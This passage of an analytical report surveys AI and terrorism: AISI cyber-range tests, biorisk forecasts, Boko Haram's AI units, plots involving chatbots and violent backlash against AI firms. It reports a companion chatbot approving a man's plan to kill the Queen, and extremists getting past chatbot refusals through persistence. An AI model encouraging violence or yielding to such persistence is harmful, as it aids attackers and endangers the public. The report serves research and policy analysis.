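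AI models then improved quickly. On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, AISI reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with no human help. The network had strengthened defences and no deliberately planted weaknesses, and both models did original security research to get in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Only that April, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat AISI's smaller, weakly defended network.

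Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Nobody was defending the network, so the models did not have to avoid detection. A setup mistake also gave them more initial access than AISI intended. AISI still thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models' cyber abilities.

Other features of the test may understate what a group could do. A real attacker doesn't have to target the hardest network and can try hundreds of companies until it finds a careless one. At $168 a run, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000. For now, the main protection is that OpenAI controls these models. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, the lag AISI measured in July, a rogue group could download a comparable model by the summer of 2027.

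The cyber and laboratory results point in opposite directions but are compatible, because an AI agent can act directly on software and get immediate feedback, and it can do neither with living cells. Biology trials therefore offer little reassurance about cyber-attacks, and a model's success against a simulated network is weak evidence that it could guide a novice through laboratory work.

### Estimating the risk of an epidemic

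No trial can measure how often somebody will deliberately start an epidemic, so the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports their estimates of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people, whether it begins with an attack or an accident.

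| Condition | Median expert's estimate per year | Chance over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without a major advance in AI | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 14% |
| The same advance, with strong safeguards and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% | 4% |

The experts expected one advance in AI to multiply the risk by five. The typical expert did not think it would happen before 2030, but when the institute and SecureBio tested existing models, they found that o3 had already reached that level in April 2025. The experts knew a great deal about biology but badly misjudged the speed of AI progress. This is a reason to distrust their other estimates too, though it does not show whether those are too high or too low.

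The forecast was also conditional on a score on expert questions. Active Site's later laboratory trial suggests that such a score can rise a long way before novices get much better at practical work. An expert who assumed the two would rise together should now lower the 1.5% estimate, at least for attacks by untrained people. The trial gives less reason to lower it for attacks by trained people.

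The most useful comparison in the forecast may be between the last two rows, where the experts expected safeguards and screening together to remove most of the added risk, even if models became as capable as specialists. Their scenario assumed that the most capable models would stay under their developers' control and that every supplier of synthetic DNA would have to screen its orders. But open-weight models remain months rather than years behind closed ones, and the American policy of November 2026 binds only buyers with federal funding and their suppliers.

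## What terrorists and extremists have done with AI so far

Tests show what a determined user could get from an AI model, but not how many terrorists ask for help or whether the answers help them. Evidence on those questions comes from propaganda, interviews with former fighters, criminal cases and the little that AI companies publish. Extremists commonly use AI to make propaganda and increasingly use it to plan attacks. Investigators have not confirmed that AI has enabled any group to acquire a mass-casualty weapon, and the Belfer Center, in its predictions, treats the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a future event.

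### Propaganda

Propaganda is the easiest use of AI to observe because its makers want people to see it. By November 2023, Tech Against Terrorism had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-made content from terrorist and extremist channels. Such counts show that the practice is common, but not that the content persuades anyone. If a group that used to make one poster a week now makes fifty, the count rises fiftyfold even if no more people see the posters.

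The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) reports that MEMRI, an institute that monitors jihadist media, found groups exploring AI to make posters, music videos, audio versions of existing texts, and films that glorify their leaders. Groups made most of these things before AI, but with more labour. The Associated Press report *Making nightmares into reality* (Klepper, 2025) describes militant groups as experimenting with AI without being sure what to do with it.

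In VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026), Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky compare how four kinds of actor use AI images and video: Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists (including "incels", men who resent women for their lack of sexual partners), and networks that celebrate violence for its own sake. Jihadist images often show lions, horses and masked fighters. They rarely show gore, and they rarely show human faces because Salafi teaching forbids it. Far-right users often make comic images of murderers. One shows the man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, riding a child's pink bicycle. The makers typically add the number of people the killer murdered, and some of the images drew many thousands of reactions on platforms such as TikTok.

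A moderator looking for violence could easily miss a picture of a man on a bicycle. In the second part of the series, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) therefore want AI safety work to reflect how each kind of actor uses AI tools.

It is much less clear whether any of this produces more attackers. A researcher at Moonshot, a counter-extremism organisation unrelated to the Chinese AI company, told DW that there "isn't necessarily evidence that AI is causally creating more terrorists". She worries more about private conversations, in which a chatbot may agree with a person's grievances and so speed up that person's path to violence. Researchers can't count those conversations the way they count posters.

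### Boko Haram's AI units

Until 2026, most evidence on terrorists' use of AI came from what they posted online, so it tended to suggest that they used AI for little besides online content. In June 2025 GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, with examples such as video editing. Antonia Juelich's study *God has helped us, and so will AI*, published by the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy on 10 July 2026, describes one of those groups' use very differently.

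Boko Haram is a jihadist movement based in north-east Nigeria. Its two rival factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is aligned with the Islamic State, and a group known as JAS. According to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced around 3.1 million.

HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. Press accounts disagree about the interview dates, but Juelich herself gives summer 2025 and early 2026. eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, an AFP report, says the study covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, though one man could describe 2025. The fighters were therefore using much weaker models than those available now, with older safeguards.

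From about 2023, Islamic State operatives trained selected ISWAP commanders in person and online, and supplied encrypted laptops and paid subscriptions. One session was attended by 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters, and a former member recalled trainers projecting the chatbot onto a big screen. JAS received training through other jihadist contacts.

Both factions then set up AI units of five to 20 people. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or the unit, which consulted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI or DeepSeek and sent back an answer. Because the units had their own staff, equipment and accounts, the factions would not lose the skill if one enthusiast died or defected.

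The table lists the main tasks former members described. Its last column gives other ways an armed group of this size could plausibly have learned the same thing.

| Task | What former members described | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| Captured weapons | Identifying, maintaining and repairing them | Manuals, former soldiers |
| Explosives | More powerful bombs, and fewer deaths among their own members | Bomb-makers in allied groups |
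| Choice of tactics | Better-coordinated attacks by smaller units | Studying their own defeats |
| Trench defences | Learning to jump them on motorcycles | Films, experienced riders |
| Review after an attack | Finding out what had gone wrong | Veteran commanders |

Juelich told AFP that chatbots offered something new compared with the internet and local experts, because fighters could ask specific questions and get step-by-step instructions. This is close to the technical support Amodei worries about, but for conventional weapons.

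The change in tactics shows how hard it is to judge the value of such help. A former fighter recalled sending 200 men into an attack in which 60 died, and said the group learned from AI that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. But losing 30% of his force gives a commander a strong reason to change tactics even without a chatbot's advice.

The motorcycle story shows more clearly that AI could not replace practice. Fighters had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film and asked AI how to do it, so that they could cross the trenches around military bases. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 died in training and eight made the jump. Another former fighter told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), but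 in this case the group needed both.

This supports the sceptics' argument that instructions do not convey tacit knowledge. However, the group did acquire the skill, and a former member said its fighters could jump the next time they attacked. An organisation that will sacrifice 18 people can practise in ways that a lone attacker or a small cell cannot. Practising this way would help it less with a biological weapon, because the people who die may be the only ones with the training.

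The AI tools sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning. Former members said these refusals were manageable because trained users could usually get an answer eventually, as GAO's investigators did in their test. AI companies replied that their safeguards had improved since 2024. The study did not test the newer models, so it can't confirm or refute that claim.

### How reliable the interviews are

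The study's 57 interviews came from only 27 people, who were recalling events from one to three years earlier. Only commanders and the AI units could use the tools, so some witnesses probably knew only what a superior had told them. A fighter who heard that "AI" had recommended a plan could not tell whether the chatbot had proposed it or the commander had already decided on it.

Former members may also exaggerate the role of AI, whether to seem useful to a researcher or to play down their own part in designing a bomb. Others may leave out whatever could incriminate them. ADF Magazine describes the witnesses as mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They were well placed to know about AI, but they would have seen more of it than most members did.

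Still, there are good reasons to believe the main account. Former members of two warring factions described similar units and training, and the same tools. Juelich told France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that working on Boko Haram for almost a decade had helped her win the former members' trust. In the same report, Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, said the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find. A witness who only wanted to boast about AI would also probably not have mentioned the 18 dead motorcyclists.

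Outside confirmation would have to come from company records, captured laptops or intelligence reports, none of which is public. The evidence is therefore strong that both factions organised themselves to use AI, but weaker that AI produced any particular improvement, such as a larger explosion. HSToday notes that the study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. ASIS International quotes a bolder passage from the report, about several AI-assisted improvements combining to enable simultaneous drone attacks at several sites, but interviews alone cannot establish that AI was the decisive factor.

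It is also unclear how far the findings apply beyond Nigeria. According to the report, similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates, because the organisation shares technical skills across its branches. That inference is reasonable, but all the witnesses came from Boko Haram.

Some former members said that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some were open to using them, but its use of AI "remains conventional", according to the report. Kempkey and colleagues expect groups with close local ties to show restraint. This applies more to ISWAP, which taxes and governs some of the people it lives among, than to JAS, which has attacked civilians more indiscriminately.

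### Plots by individuals

Individuals and small cells leave better records than insurgents, because police can search their phones after an arrest. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”*, a review published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. It leaves out cases where people only made or shared propaganda. The table compares four of the best-known recent cases with an older one from Britain.

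| Case | Outcome | What AI allegedly supplied | Would a search engine have done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Police arrested a man with a crossbow who meant to kill the Queen | Conversation and encouragement | No |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | The attacker died; seven people had minor injuries | Answers about explosives | Probably |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | The bomber died; four people were injured | Research on explosives | Probably, though perhaps more slowly |
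| Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | A 16-year-old stabbed three girls at school, who survived | Reportedly, help with planning and a manifesto | For facts, yes; for the writing, no |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Police arrested a teenager before any attack | Help with possible planning | Unknown, because the details are not public |

The Las Vegas attacker was a serving member of the US Army's special forces who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel. Police published some of his questions to ChatGPT. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had also warned him against illegal activity. His military training meant he was far from a novice, so this case is poor evidence that AI gives violent loners an expert's ability.

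The FBI says the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs used an AI chat program to look up information about explosives. Prosecutors charged another man, who died in custody before trial, with sending the bomber large amounts of the chemical he needed. If the allegation is true, the bomber depended on an accomplice for the chemical, and tighter control of it might have stopped him regardless of what he had learned from the chatbot.

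In the crossbow case, a chatbot gave encouragement rather than technical help. Jaswant Singh Chail, a lonely man, told a companion chatbot that he planned to kill someone, and it responded with approval. A court later sentenced him to nine years in prison. A search engine would not have praised his plan, and a friend might have called the police. An attacker with a simple weapon doesn't need AI to learn how it works, so approval may matter more to him than any technical answer.

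Counts of AI-assisted plots also depend on what analysts include. The man who drove into a crowd in New Orleans on 1 January 2025, killing 14 people, is on MEMRI's list because he wore smart glasses with AI features. Broekaert and Clarke write that he used the glasses for reconnaissance. He could have filmed the streets with an ordinary camera, so the case adds hardly any evidence on whether AI makes attackers more capable.

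The number of cases seems to be growing. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes research by Broekaert and Webber that found a significant rise during 2025 in documented plots involving commercial AI tools. The plotters used these tools to learn faster, picture how an attack might go and get interactive guidance. Attacks on AI companies are a separate matter, since AI is the target.

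### What AI companies disclose

The companies that run chatbots have the best evidence of how extremists use AI, because they can see what suspicious users asked and what the model answered. Their published threat reports have dealt mostly with state-backed influence campaigns, fraud and hacking. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. That November, it attributed a spying campaign against about thirty targets to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had used Claude for 80% to 90% of the work.

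These cases are relevant to terrorism because they show that AI agents can do skilled work in real attacks as well as in AISI's simulated networks. The first also suggests that one person can now run a campaign that would once have needed a team. But the attackers wanted money or secrets, so neither case shows that a terrorist group has tried to use an agent to destroy anything.

Terrorists may be scarce in these reports because few of them use the services, or because companies fail to recognise them. Contacts outside Nigeria helped Boko Haram's units manage their accounts and subscriptions, and some of the units' questions, such as how to jump a motorcycle, would have looked harmless. Companies may also pass the most serious cases to the police without publishing anything about them.

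A company can also ban a dangerous user without alerting anyone who could intervene. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had banned the attacker's account the previous June over violent content, but had decided that the case did not meet its threshold for informing the police.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that they work with others to counter such misuse. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the paper that the evidence remains scattered among companies that see suspicious accounts, intelligence agencies that hold secret reports and researchers who conduct interviews. She has proposed a centre where governments and companies could combine this evidence.

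Some extremists worry about how much AI companies can see. According to BISI's *ISIS's Adoption of Generative AI Tools*, a media outlet that supports the Islamic State published a guide in English and Arabic in April 2025 that warned followers about privacy and data collection. Monitoring may therefore deter some users before a company bans them.

### The missing comparison

Researchers can compare volunteers with and without AI in a trial, but nobody can rerun the Palm Springs bombing with the chatbot switched off.

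The share of plots that involve AI is a poor measure of how much AI helps plotters, because they use the same everyday tools as other people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police uncover 50 plots in a year and that 40% of people like the plotters use chatbots for ordinary questions. About 20 of the plots would involve a chatbot even if it made no difference to any of them. If police uncovered another 50 plots the next year and 70% of such people now used chatbots, the number would rise to about 35. Newspapers could accurately report a 75% increase in plots involving chatbots, even though AI had not caused or improved any attack.

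The cases that reach the public are also a biased sample. Police now know to look for chat records, so they find AI use they would have missed in 2023. Those records may help catch careless plotters, while people who successfully use a private model leave less evidence. Nobody counts the people who gave up because a chatbot refused to help or talked them out of it.

Comparing Boko Haram before and after it adopted AI would not show how much AI helped either. Juelich thinks AI skills are spreading between jihadist groups along the same routes that have long carried knowledge of weapons, drones and tactics. A foreign trainer who taught the group to use AI may also have been an experienced bomb-maker. If the group's bombs became more powerful after the visit, an observer could not tell how much of the improvement came from the chatbot and how much from the trainer's own expertise.

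Researchers might get a better comparison from units whose commanders were trained at different times. If some units learned to use AI a year before others, researchers could check whether the earlier units' losses fell or their attacks became deadlier sooner. But Boko Haram chose whom to train, probably its best commanders, whose units might have improved faster anyway. Researchers would also need reliable records of which unit carried out each attack.

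Without this comparison, each side can fit the same facts into its own view. In Leiden University's *AI increases the operational capabilities of terrorist groups* (2026), Klein calls AI a "force multiplier" that makes existing tactics more effective without creating new forms of terrorism. Byman and Subrahmanian likewise expect the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". People who fear a catastrophe can accept this about the models of 2024 and still expect better models to help the same units with deadlier weapons. Jonathan Hall, who reviews Britain's terrorism laws, said in 2025 that the absence of attacks enabled by generative AI could mean the issue was "overblown", as Nair reported for the website LADbible. The plots identified since then weaken that argument for ordinary attacks, but not for weapons of mass destruction.

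Analysts could narrow the dispute if they had access to an attacker's chat records after an attack. They could compare each answer with what a web search would have found, as Tech Against Terrorism did with its test questions. They could also see whether the attacker followed the advice, and whether the advice corrected a mistake that would have made the attack fail. They would still have to guess whether he would have found the same correction elsewhere, or lost interest without a chatbot that kept answering him.

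## How the public has turned on feared technologies and their makers

Counts of plots that involve AI leave out attacks in which AI is the target. In April 2026 a young man allegedly threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Four days earlier someone had fired 13 shots at the house of an Indianapolis councilman who supported a data centre, a large computing site that runs AI. In November, voters in ten American states decided 41 local questions about data centres, and the industry won one of them.

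The lawful votes and the illegal attacks are both part of a longer history of people reacting to technologies they fear. That history is relevant to rogue groups because hostility to AI could produce violent groups of its own, and could also push governments into rules that affect fringe technology groups with no violent aims.

### Six earlier disputes

| Case | Feared harm | Whom people blamed | Lawful protest | Violence | Law and outcome |
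|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, England, 1811–1816 | Lower wages, ruined trades | Employers who used the machines | Petitions to Parliament | Machine-breaking, a murder | Death penalty for frame-breaking; the machines spread |
| Recombinant DNA, Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–1977 | Escape of a dangerous organism | Harvard and MIT | Public hearings | None | City safety rules; research resumed |
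| IVF, Britain and elsewhere, from the 1970s | Damaged babies, interference with nature | Doctors and embryologists | Religious and scientific objections | No campaign against it | Regulation and wide acceptance |
| Theodore Kaczynski, United States, 1978–1995 | Loss of human freedom | Scientists, engineers, executives | None of note | 16 bombs, three deaths | Life in prison; research went on |
| Earth Liberation Front, United States, 1990s and 2000s | Damage to nature | Companies and universities | A large, separate environmental movement | Arson, no deaths | Long prison terms; research went on |
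| Clonaid, 2002 | Damaged children, loss of dignity | The company and its religious movement | Condemnation, a lawsuit | None | Bans in some countries, no US federal ban |

The original Luddites were skilled textile workers who used machines every day, though "Luddite" now means someone who dislikes technology. They objected to the machines that, according to *The Nights of King Ludd*, did the work with a fraction of the labour and turned a skilled profession into low-grade piecework. Nottinghamshire knitters often spared the frames of employers who paid the customary rate. Workers had little legal recourse because trade unions were illegal, Parliament had repealed old protections for the wool trades in 1809, and the House of Lords rejected a bill to regulate the knitting trade in 1812.

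The Luddites destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in the first three months of their campaign, and in April 1812 some of them shot and killed William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner. The government sent thousands of soldiers, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. The Luddites lost, but the English farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830 had more success. Economic historians have found that the riots materially delayed the spread of the machines in the affected counties.

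The dispute in Cambridge began when Harvard planned to build a laboratory for recombinant-DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had raised the alarm themselves, pausing some experiments in 1974 and agreeing on precautions at a conference in California in 1975. Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, thought the laboratory's neighbors should have a say too. In July 1976, after two crowded hearings, the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments, and it later extended the halt.

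The council then gave the question to a board of residents that included a structural engineer, a nurse and the owner of a heating-oil business. The board listened to scientists on both sides for months and concluded that the work could go ahead under the federal guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council made these conditions law in February 1977. Cambridge later became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology, and companies that settled there knew what the rules were.

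Hostility to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, faded quickly. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work of Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, partly over doubts about its safety and ethics. Critics predicted abnormal babies, but Louise Brown, the first child born through IVF, was healthy at her birth in July 1978. A Gallup poll the next month found that about 60% of Americans favoured the procedure. Britain set up a licensing authority under a 1990 act. More than ten million children have been born through IVF.

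Two things helped IVF that may not help other technologies. The most frightening prediction about it could be checked quickly, because each healthy birth was evidence against it. The benefit also went to people the public knew and sympathised with. IVF still has opponents, including the Catholic Church. In 2024, Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos count as children, which led several clinics to suspend treatment until the state legislature gave them legal protection. The man who bombed the Palm Springs fertility clinic in 2025 seems to have objected to birth in general rather than to IVF in particular.

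### Clonaid's unproven baby

Clonaid is the closest precedent for a religious group that claims to possess a feared technology. Claude Vorilhon, a French former motoring journalist who calls himself Raël, founded the company in 1997. His followers, the Raëlians, believe that aliens created humanity by genetic engineering and that cloning is a step towards eternal life. On 27 December 2002 Clonaid's director, the chemist Brigitte Boisselier, announced the birth of a cloned girl called Eve.

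Boisselier promised independent DNA tests. The journalist who was to organise them gave up in early January, saying that his team had no access to the family and that the claim might be a hoax. Nobody outside the company has confirmed that the child exists. A Florida lawyer, Bernard Siegel, nevertheless asked a court to appoint a guardian for the child, and politicians in several countries called for bans.

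The campaign for laws against human cloning was already well under way when Clonaid's claim gave it publicity. The US House of Representatives voted for a ban in July 2001, by 265 to 162, and for a similar one in February 2003, after the claim, by a smaller majority of 241 to 155. The Senate passed neither bill. France made reproductive cloning a crime in 2004, and the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against human cloning in 2005, but both efforts had started before the claim.

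A group that announced it had built an uncontrollable AI might well have a similar effect, even if the claim was false. The claim could be harder to check than Clonaid's, which could have been tested with just blood samples from the mother and child.

### Attacks on laboratories

Kaczynski and the Earth Liberation Front (ELF) chose violence in a country with a free press, elections and courts. Kaczynski's bombs injured 23 people. He targeted individuals he took to represent industrial society, and in June 1993 he badly wounded a geneticist and a computer scientist within two days. In September 1995 the *Washington Post* printed his manifesto, and his brother recognised the ideas and the style. The FBI arrested him in April 1996.

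The ELF was a network of saboteurs with no central command. It first attacked industries such as logging and later destroyed genetically modified crops at university research farms. In May 2001 members burned down a horticulture centre at the University of Washington because they mistakenly believed that a scientist there was genetically engineering poplar trees. The fire also damaged other researchers' work on restoring endangered plants.

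Anti-technology attackers have also struck outside the United States. Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger* (2025) describes a mail bomb that injured two scientists at a Mexican technology institute in August 2011, leaving one with a perforated lung. Research in the field did not stop in any of these cases, but scientists were injured, lost work and came to fear their mail.

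### Three kinds of grievance

In *Stop the Machines* (2025), terrorism researcher Mauro Lubrano tries to explain what such different attackers share. He introduces the book by suggesting that an uprising against machines may come before any uprising by them. His framework distinguishes three kinds of grievance, and the examples in the table apply it to the cases here.

| Grievance | What people object to | Earlier example | Example involving AI |
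|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Lost work, exploitation, growing inequality | Luddites | A town whose electricity bills rise after a data centre opens |
| Ontological | Loss of meaning, identity and control over one's life | Kaczynski | A translator who feels that a lifetime's skill has become worthless |
| Existential | A threat to humanity, nature or civilisation | ELF | Someone who expects AI to kill everyone |

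One person can hold all three grievances, but it helps to distinguish them because they call for different remedies. A company can compensate a town for higher bills, and a government can retrain a worker, though retraining may not restore the worker's pride. Neither remedy would satisfy someone who expects human extinction.

Lubrano finds violent forms of these grievances in three milieus: insurrectionary anarchism, eco-extremism and eco-fascism. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Stop the Machines* (2021), argued that the milieus have different stories and goals but use similar methods and share an apocalyptic outlook that has put them on a path of escalation. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* applies almost the same categories to American history and mentions the Zizians as part of the recent concern. The label fits the Zizians badly, since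 none of the killings that prosecutors attribute to them had a technological target.

Terrorism researchers who apply Lubrano's framework to AI have added the idea of an "accountability gap": an AI system can harm someone without any one person having decided to do so. A worker may lose a job to an automated system though no manager singled that worker out, or a program may reject a benefits claim from someone its designers knew nothing about. When the injured person cannot find who is responsible, the anger shifts to more visible targets, such as a famous executive, a local politician who approved a building, the building itself or the substation that supplies it.

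The same researchers describe a "tempo problem". Labour law, welfare systems and schools take years or decades to adjust to a new technology, but AI has spread much faster, so more people may give up on lawful protest and turn to violence. The researchers also expect some attackers to come from inside the industry, such as a developer who decides the work is immoral.

The accountability gap explains well how attackers choose targets, but it explains less well why they attack. Luddites knew who was cutting their wages and attacked anyway. The gap also exists outside AI. In John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath* (1939), a farmer being evicted by a bank learns that the tractor driver, the local manager and the directors in the East are all following someone else's orders, and asks, "Who can we shoot?" Most people in that position don't shoot anyone, so the theory describes only conditions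 that make violence possible. Its supporters have not yet tested it against a representative set of cases.

Politicians can also lawfully make one person the symbol of a diffuse harm. In Ohio's 2026 Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and won.

### The attacks of April 2026

Ron Gibson, a councilman in Indianapolis, had backed a data centre in the Martindale-Brightwood neighbourhood. On the morning of 6 April police found bullet holes in his door, and Gibson's photographs show a note reading "No Data Centers". His young son was at home, but nobody was hurt. According to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026), opposition to such projects was widespread in the county but had never turned violent before. Gibson did not change his position. CBS News reported that police called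 the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident" and that the FBI was assisting them. Police had not identified a suspect in early April, and no arrest has come to light since.

The defendant in the San Francisco case is Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who allegedly set fire to a gate at Sam Altman's home at about four in the morning on 10 April. Prosecutors say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill everyone inside, and that he carried a list of AI executives' names and addresses. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) quotes court documents that describe writings about the risk from AI and "our impending extinction".

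On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, as Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026) reports. He also faces federal charges of attempted destruction of property by explosives and possession of an unregistered firearm, according to Courthouse News. His public defender, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026), called the incident "a property crime at best", since nobody was injured.

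Police have considered whether he had help, and in June they were looking for a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is thin evidence of a conspiracy. At the latest reported hearing, on 8 July, a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) adds that his lawyer attributes his actions to acute psychosis and says he is now receiving treatment.

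If the allegations are true, the two attacks arose from different grievances. The note in Indianapolis was about a data centre, and its author may have had no opinion on AI. The writings in the San Francisco case are about the end of humanity. Many people, including prominent AI researchers, think extinction is a real possibility and campaign peacefully, though the belief may look more dangerous than anger over a data centre because it seems to justify almost anything. Illness, isolation or an admired example may matter more than the belief, but a single case with a disputed diagnosis is not enough to tell.

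In *War Against Technology*, Lubrano (2026) describes the attacks as part of a widespread series of sabotage and terrorist attacks in Europe and North America, with a timeline that begins with an anarchist cell's arson attack on a construction site in November 2025. The incidents are real, but some of the apparent growth may come from how analysts label them. Ten years ago an analyst would probably have classified an anarchist arson attack as anarchism and a shooting over a planning dispute as local crime. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), Lubrano also warns against treating legitimate worries about technology as a security problem.

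### What voters and polls say about AI

The lawful opposition is much larger. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counts 41 local ballot measures related to data centres on 3 November, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. Voters in Piqua, Urbana and three other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, and four more communities banned those that use over 25 megawatts. A Wisconsin measure requires voters' approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the Illinois measures were only advisory. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

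Citizens, rather than elected officials, introduced more than half of the measures through initiatives, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people on the doorstep almost always brought up utility bills and data centres. Others object to noise, air pollution and water use. Mahoney traces the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a site owned by Elon Musk's xAI.

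| Date | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Americans in a poll | 44% would welcome a data centre nearby |
| June 2026 | Voters in Monterey Park, California | 86% for a ban |
| October 2026 | Ohioans in a university poll | 71% for a temporary ban on new construction |
| November 2026 | Voters in the local measures | 77% against data centres |

The September 2025 poll comes from Fortune (2025), and the Monterey Park result from CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). The four figures come from different places and different questions, so they do not form a trend. Someone who would not welcome a data centre may not want to ban one. Most towns that hold a vote are also places where enough people were already angry to demand it, so the 77% surely overstates national opposition. The Ohio poll avoids that problem because it covered the whole state, and the Washington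 Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* gives a similar figure in its headline.

Opposition to a data centre is also a poor measure of fear of AI, because a resident may use a chatbot every day and still object to living next to the cooling fans. Polls on AI itself show broader unease. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in 2025. Concern was therefore widespread before data centres became a national issue, and it stopped rising for a while.

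A March 2026 NBC poll found that AI's net favourability, the share of people with a positive view of it minus the share with a negative one, was −44 among people aged 18 to 34 and +2 among men over 50. Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, so familiarity has not led them to accept AI as it helped people accept IVF. One likely reason is that young adults expect to lose out because of AI, which may compete with graduates for their first jobs, whereas couples who tried IVF hoped to have a child.

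None of these polls asked whether respondents would support violence, so they cannot be used to estimate the number of potential attackers. If concern rises from 40% to 50%, the number of potential attackers might not rise by a quarter, or at all.

### How much of a pattern there is

Three of the six earlier disputes involved violence, but that share probably overstates how common violence is, because people remember the Luddites and Kaczynski for being violent. If 200 technologies had seriously alarmed people and only those three cases had led to attacks, the true rate would be 1.5%, not 50%. In the United States, mechanical switches took over the work of many telephone operators, most of them young women, between about 1920 and 1940. The operators did not organize a sabotage campaign, so people rarely mention them in discussions of AI.

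The idea that closed institutions lead to violence fits some of the cases. Parliament gave the Luddites nothing, while Cambridge gave worried residents a hearing and a board. But the Cambridge residents were not going hungry, and nobody had yet suffered the harm they feared, so the open council is only one of several possible reasons the dispute stayed peaceful. Kaczynski and the ELF fit the idea badly unless losing an argument counts as being shut out, and by that standard almost anyone in a democracy could feel ignored.

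The data-centre votes offer a better test than the old cases of whether lawful success reduces violence. If it does, places where residents won a vote should see fewer threats and attacks over the next few years than similar places where a company built against local wishes. Researchers would need to compare several hundred communities because attacks are so rare. A state or federal law that overrode the local bans would allow another comparison. AI companies have already lobbied Congress for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

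Backlash has also done some good. Cambridge's rules reassured residents without stopping the research, and Britain's licensing system let IVF and embryo research continue under limits that most of the public accepted. In both places the authorities took the fear seriously, asked outsiders to examine it and wrote rules about what laboratories did. The American cloning bills would have gone further than was needed to address the fear, banning the cloning of embryos for medical research as well as the cloning of babies, although the two have very different purposes.

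### Guilt by association

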